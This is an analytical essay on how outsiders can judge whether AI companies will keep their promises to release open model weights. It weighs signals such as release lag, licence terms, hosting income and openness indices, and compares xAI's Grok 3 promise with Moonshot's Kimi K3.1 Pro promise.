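Past lags between selling a model and releasing its weights would have been a good guide to several promises. A developer who knew that Grok 2's weights had taken a year had reason to doubt that Grok 3's would take six months, while Moonshot's habit of publishing at once or within days made its dates believable. Reflection had never released a model, so it had no past lag to measure. A company can also make its lag look shorter by calling the first months of sales a "preview" or by quickly publishing a weaker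 version.

### Licence terms and completeness

Anyone can check a model's licence to see whether rivals may host it, whether the company can withdraw permission, and whether users may train other models on its outputs. The number of hosts shows how much these terms matter in practice. Moonshot's licence requires most hosting companies to sign an agreement, yet 18 services offered K3.1 Pro within weeks. The only service listed for Mistral Large 4 is Mistral's own, though the list covers only services that Artificial Analysis measures, and other hosts may follow.

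Names such as "modified MIT" can make a licence sound freer than it is, but companies may not enforce strict terms. Lambert writes that almost nobody complies with clauses requiring a product to display the model's name, and that licences have not yet determined which models people adopt.

Licences are a poor guide to whether a company will release its next model. xAI published Grok-1 under Apache 2.0 and then left Grok 3 closed. Alibaba promised to release Qwen2.5-Max under Apache 2.0 but did not. A licence is a better guide to who will benefit if the release happens.

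A complete release includes more than the finished model. The base weights, saved before the training that turns a model into a chatbot, are easier to adapt for other purposes. A technical report and training recipe let others learn from the work, and the data lets them check it. Moonshot published a report and supporting software with Kimi K3, whereas xAI published only the finished Grok 2 model.

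Publishing training methods and data puts a company that plans to close its next model at a disadvantage, because competitors can use the methods. A long report can still leave out every detail that matters, and a company can "disclose" its data by listing only broad categories. Judging releases by completeness would have correctly counted against Grok 3. But Meta and Reflection both kept their training data private and still published the weights they had promised, so an incomplete release is only weak evidence of bad faith.

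### Staff, computing power and money

Outsiders can see some of the work a company puts into open models. Its engineers may contribute to shared software or answer bug reports from people who run the model themselves, and it may advertise jobs on open-model teams. Spending is harder to trace because companies, including Nvidia, rarely report it separately for open models.

The most informative spending is on work that would be wasted if the weights stayed private, such as Reflection's templates for fine-tuning Beam.

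This sign would have helped in judging two promises. In spring 2025, OpenAI planned to consult developers and bring in outside testers for its open model. Those plans correctly suggested that it would release the model, even though it had not released an open-weight language model in six years. Anyone who had asked where Reflection would train its first model had reason to doubt its early 2026 target.

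### Income when others run the model

A company that earns money when other firms run its model has a lasting reason to release the weights. Nvidia sells chips to those firms, and Moonshot requires large hosts to sign agreements that probably give it a share of their revenue. xAI appears to earn nothing when people download Grok 2.

Hosts' prices can hint at private agreements with the developer. Willison (2026) found that seven providers were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on the day Moonshot published the weights. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If the hosts paid Moonshot nothing, competition should have pushed their prices lower, so the matching prices suggest that they do pay. But a shortage of chips would also keep prices high. Moonshot was short of computing power that month,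 and its hosts may have been too.

Income from hosting open models explains a company's general release policy better than it predicts a single release. OpenAI earns nothing when another firm hosts gpt-oss, yet it released the model as promised. Alibaba earns money when customers run open models on its cloud, but it broke its promises to release the weights of QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max.

### Releasing a model when it is costly

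The hardest sign to fake is a company giving away a model that it could have sold exclusively at a high price. DeepSeek did this with R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot did it with K3 when more customers wanted the model than Moonshot could serve. Outsiders can estimate the cost from how the model ranked on the day of release, whether the company had already launched a better one, and how much of its income came from selling access.

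Releasing Llama 3.1 cost Meta little revenue, though many developers took it as proof of commitment to open weights. Meta kept its best models closed once it wanted to sell them. A release that costs a company revenue is therefore good evidence of commitment only while its business stays roughly the same.

A single open release is also weak evidence of a lasting policy. Alibaba released the weights of a flagship model in August 2026 but kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. DeepSeek's record is much more convincing because it has published the weights of its main models for nearly two years.

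### What the openness indices leave out

Several organisations score openness. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its Openness Index in December 2025 to show researchers, developers and consumers how available and transparent a model is. Its *Openness Index Methodology* gives each model up to 6 points for its weights and licence and up to 12 for its training data and methods, then converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100.

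Under these rules, a model with downloadable weights, a plain Apache 2.0 licence and a disclosed architecture, but nothing else, scores 7 points, or 39 on the final scale. If its licence requires users to credit the maker, it scores 5 points, or 28. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the Swiss model Apertus are among the leaders in Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, with 89 each. OpenAI's closed model o3 scores 6.

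The openness index doesn't account for time, capability or money. A company would get the same score for publishing a model on launch day or five years later. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 83 for openness but only 14 on the Intelligence Index, so Nvidia discloses a lot about a model that is far from the frontier. The openness index also scores one model at a time, so a company can get an excellent score for a small model while keeping its best one closed.

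The Model Openness Framework, which researchers working with the Linux Foundation published in 2024, sorts models into three classes. The lowest requires the weights, the architecture and documentation such as a technical report. The second adds the code for training and running the model, and the highest adds the training data. Each part must have an open licence, so K3 would probably fail even the lowest class because of its hosting clause. The framework's licence requirements are stricter than Artificial Analysis's, but it doesn't cover the release date or the model's quality.

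Stanford researchers score companies on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes their method, which lets companies clarify their practices after the initial scoring. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information such as the model's size and architecture. Mistral probably scored so low because its flagship model was closed for most of 2025. The Stanford team found that more open companies tend to be more transparent, but not always. A company can also raise its score by writing better documents, without releasing a model's weights.

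Openwashing means presenting a product as open when little or none of it is. *How Open Are Open Models?* describes how researchers at Radboud University tested such claims by rating 40 language models and six image generators as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 features, including source code, training data and licence. In an extreme case, the privacy company Proton called its assistant Lumo open source, but reviewers for the European Open Source AI Index found that nothing about it was open.

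An index can detect openwashing, which misdescribes something a company has already released, but not a broken promise about something it hasn't released. Musk's description of Grok 2.5 as open source was openwashing by the standard of the European Open Source AI Index, which requires data, code, weights and methods. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" instead. Labeling a model accurately takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence that a company will publish its next one.

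### Testing a safety exception

When a company says a model is too dangerous to publish, it may be right, and outsiders usually can't repeat its tests. But they can ask whether it published its criteria before it had the results, whether it released its evidence, and whether it set a date to review the decision.

OpenAI handled its July 2025 delay of gpt-oss reasonably well. It had written down its risk levels in advance and published its study with the weights, but it didn't say when the delay would end. When it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it had published no criteria and had little evidence, but it said it would review the decision in six months. Wang cited safety as a reason to keep Muse Spark closed but gave no threshold or date.

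Published criteria are not enough without evidence that the company applied them. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta had a safety framework when it released Llama 4 but published no assessment of the models against it, and the framework didn't require one. They add that one company may release, with minimal testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

If open models trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, a company that withholds a model for its hacking skills should review the decision after about half a year, because somebody else will probably have published an equally capable model by then. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The danger is therefore real, but one company can protect people only for a while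 by withholding a model. The protection would last longer if most companies did the same.

Moonshot published a weakened K3.1 Pro instead of withholding the model. According to Mint, the company didn't want to release an open model with hacking abilities pushed to their "absolute limits". Moonshot measured the reduction itself and stated no threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the published model is safe. But a company that refuses to publish a model at all should explain why a weakened version wouldn't do. A good reason might be that attackers could easily train the missing skills back in.

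Companies can game these questions too. They could set a threshold so low that every strong model crosses it, or postpone the review repeatedly. The questions are also hard to validate, because no company has yet permanently withheld a promised model on safety grounds.

### Grok 3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, sign by sign

On 23 August 2025, Musk promised to open Grok 3 in about six months. On 23 October 2026, Moonshot promised to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November. The table uses only conduct that outsiders could see on those dates.

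| Sign | xAI, Grok 3 | Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best closed and best open models | Grok 4 against Grok 2.5, two generations apart | K3.1 Pro against K3, 61.2% to 55.95% on a programming test | Moonshot designed and ran the test |
| Lag of the previous release | 12 months | 11 days | One release may not be typical |
| Previous licence | No training of other large models | Large hosts need an agreement | The more harmful restriction depends on the user |
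| Completeness | Finished model only | Technical report and software for running it | How useful the report is |
| Staff and money | Nothing visible | Work with hosting partners | Moonshot needed some of this work for its own service |
| Income when others run the model | None apparent | Probably a share of hosts' revenue | The agreements are private |
| Costly release | Grok-1 in 2024, its best model then | K3, its best model, in high demand | How much xAI gave up with Grok-1 |

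The Tribune reported the two scores in the first row. Almost every sign favours Moonshot, the company that kept its promise.

The contrast wasn't as obvious in August 2025 as it looks now. xAI had opened two of its older models, and it published Grok 2.5 on the day Musk promised to open Grok 3. An observer could have concluded that xAI delivers slowly. Someone who gave more weight to Grok-1, which xAI opened while it was still the company's best model, might reasonably have thought xAI was more likely than not to open Grok 3.

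Counting each row separately would also exaggerate the evidence, because the gap, the lag and the costly release all largely reflect the fact that Moonshot publishes its best model soon after launch. Suppose an observer is initially 50% confident that a company is sincere, and thinks each of these signs is four times as likely from a sincere company as from an insincere one. If the signs were independent, the three together would raise that confidence to about 98%. If they amount to a single sign, it should rise only to 80%. The right figure is somewhere between, probably nearer 80%.

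Moonshot also gave itself only 12 days, while Musk gave himself about six months. Companies have met every deadline of less than a month, so an observer who looked only at the dates would have reached the same verdict as one who used the seven signs.

Meta's promise of 10 August 2026 is a harder test, because its deadline was short but its recent conduct was discouraging. Its last large open models were 16 months old, it had kept its large Muse models closed, and it had just begun selling access to outside developers. Anyone judging Meta by this conduct would have wrongly expected no release. The conduct did suggest what kind of release to expect, because a company that had just started selling access had good reason to restrict other hosts and keep its strongest model for its own customers. In October Meta did both.
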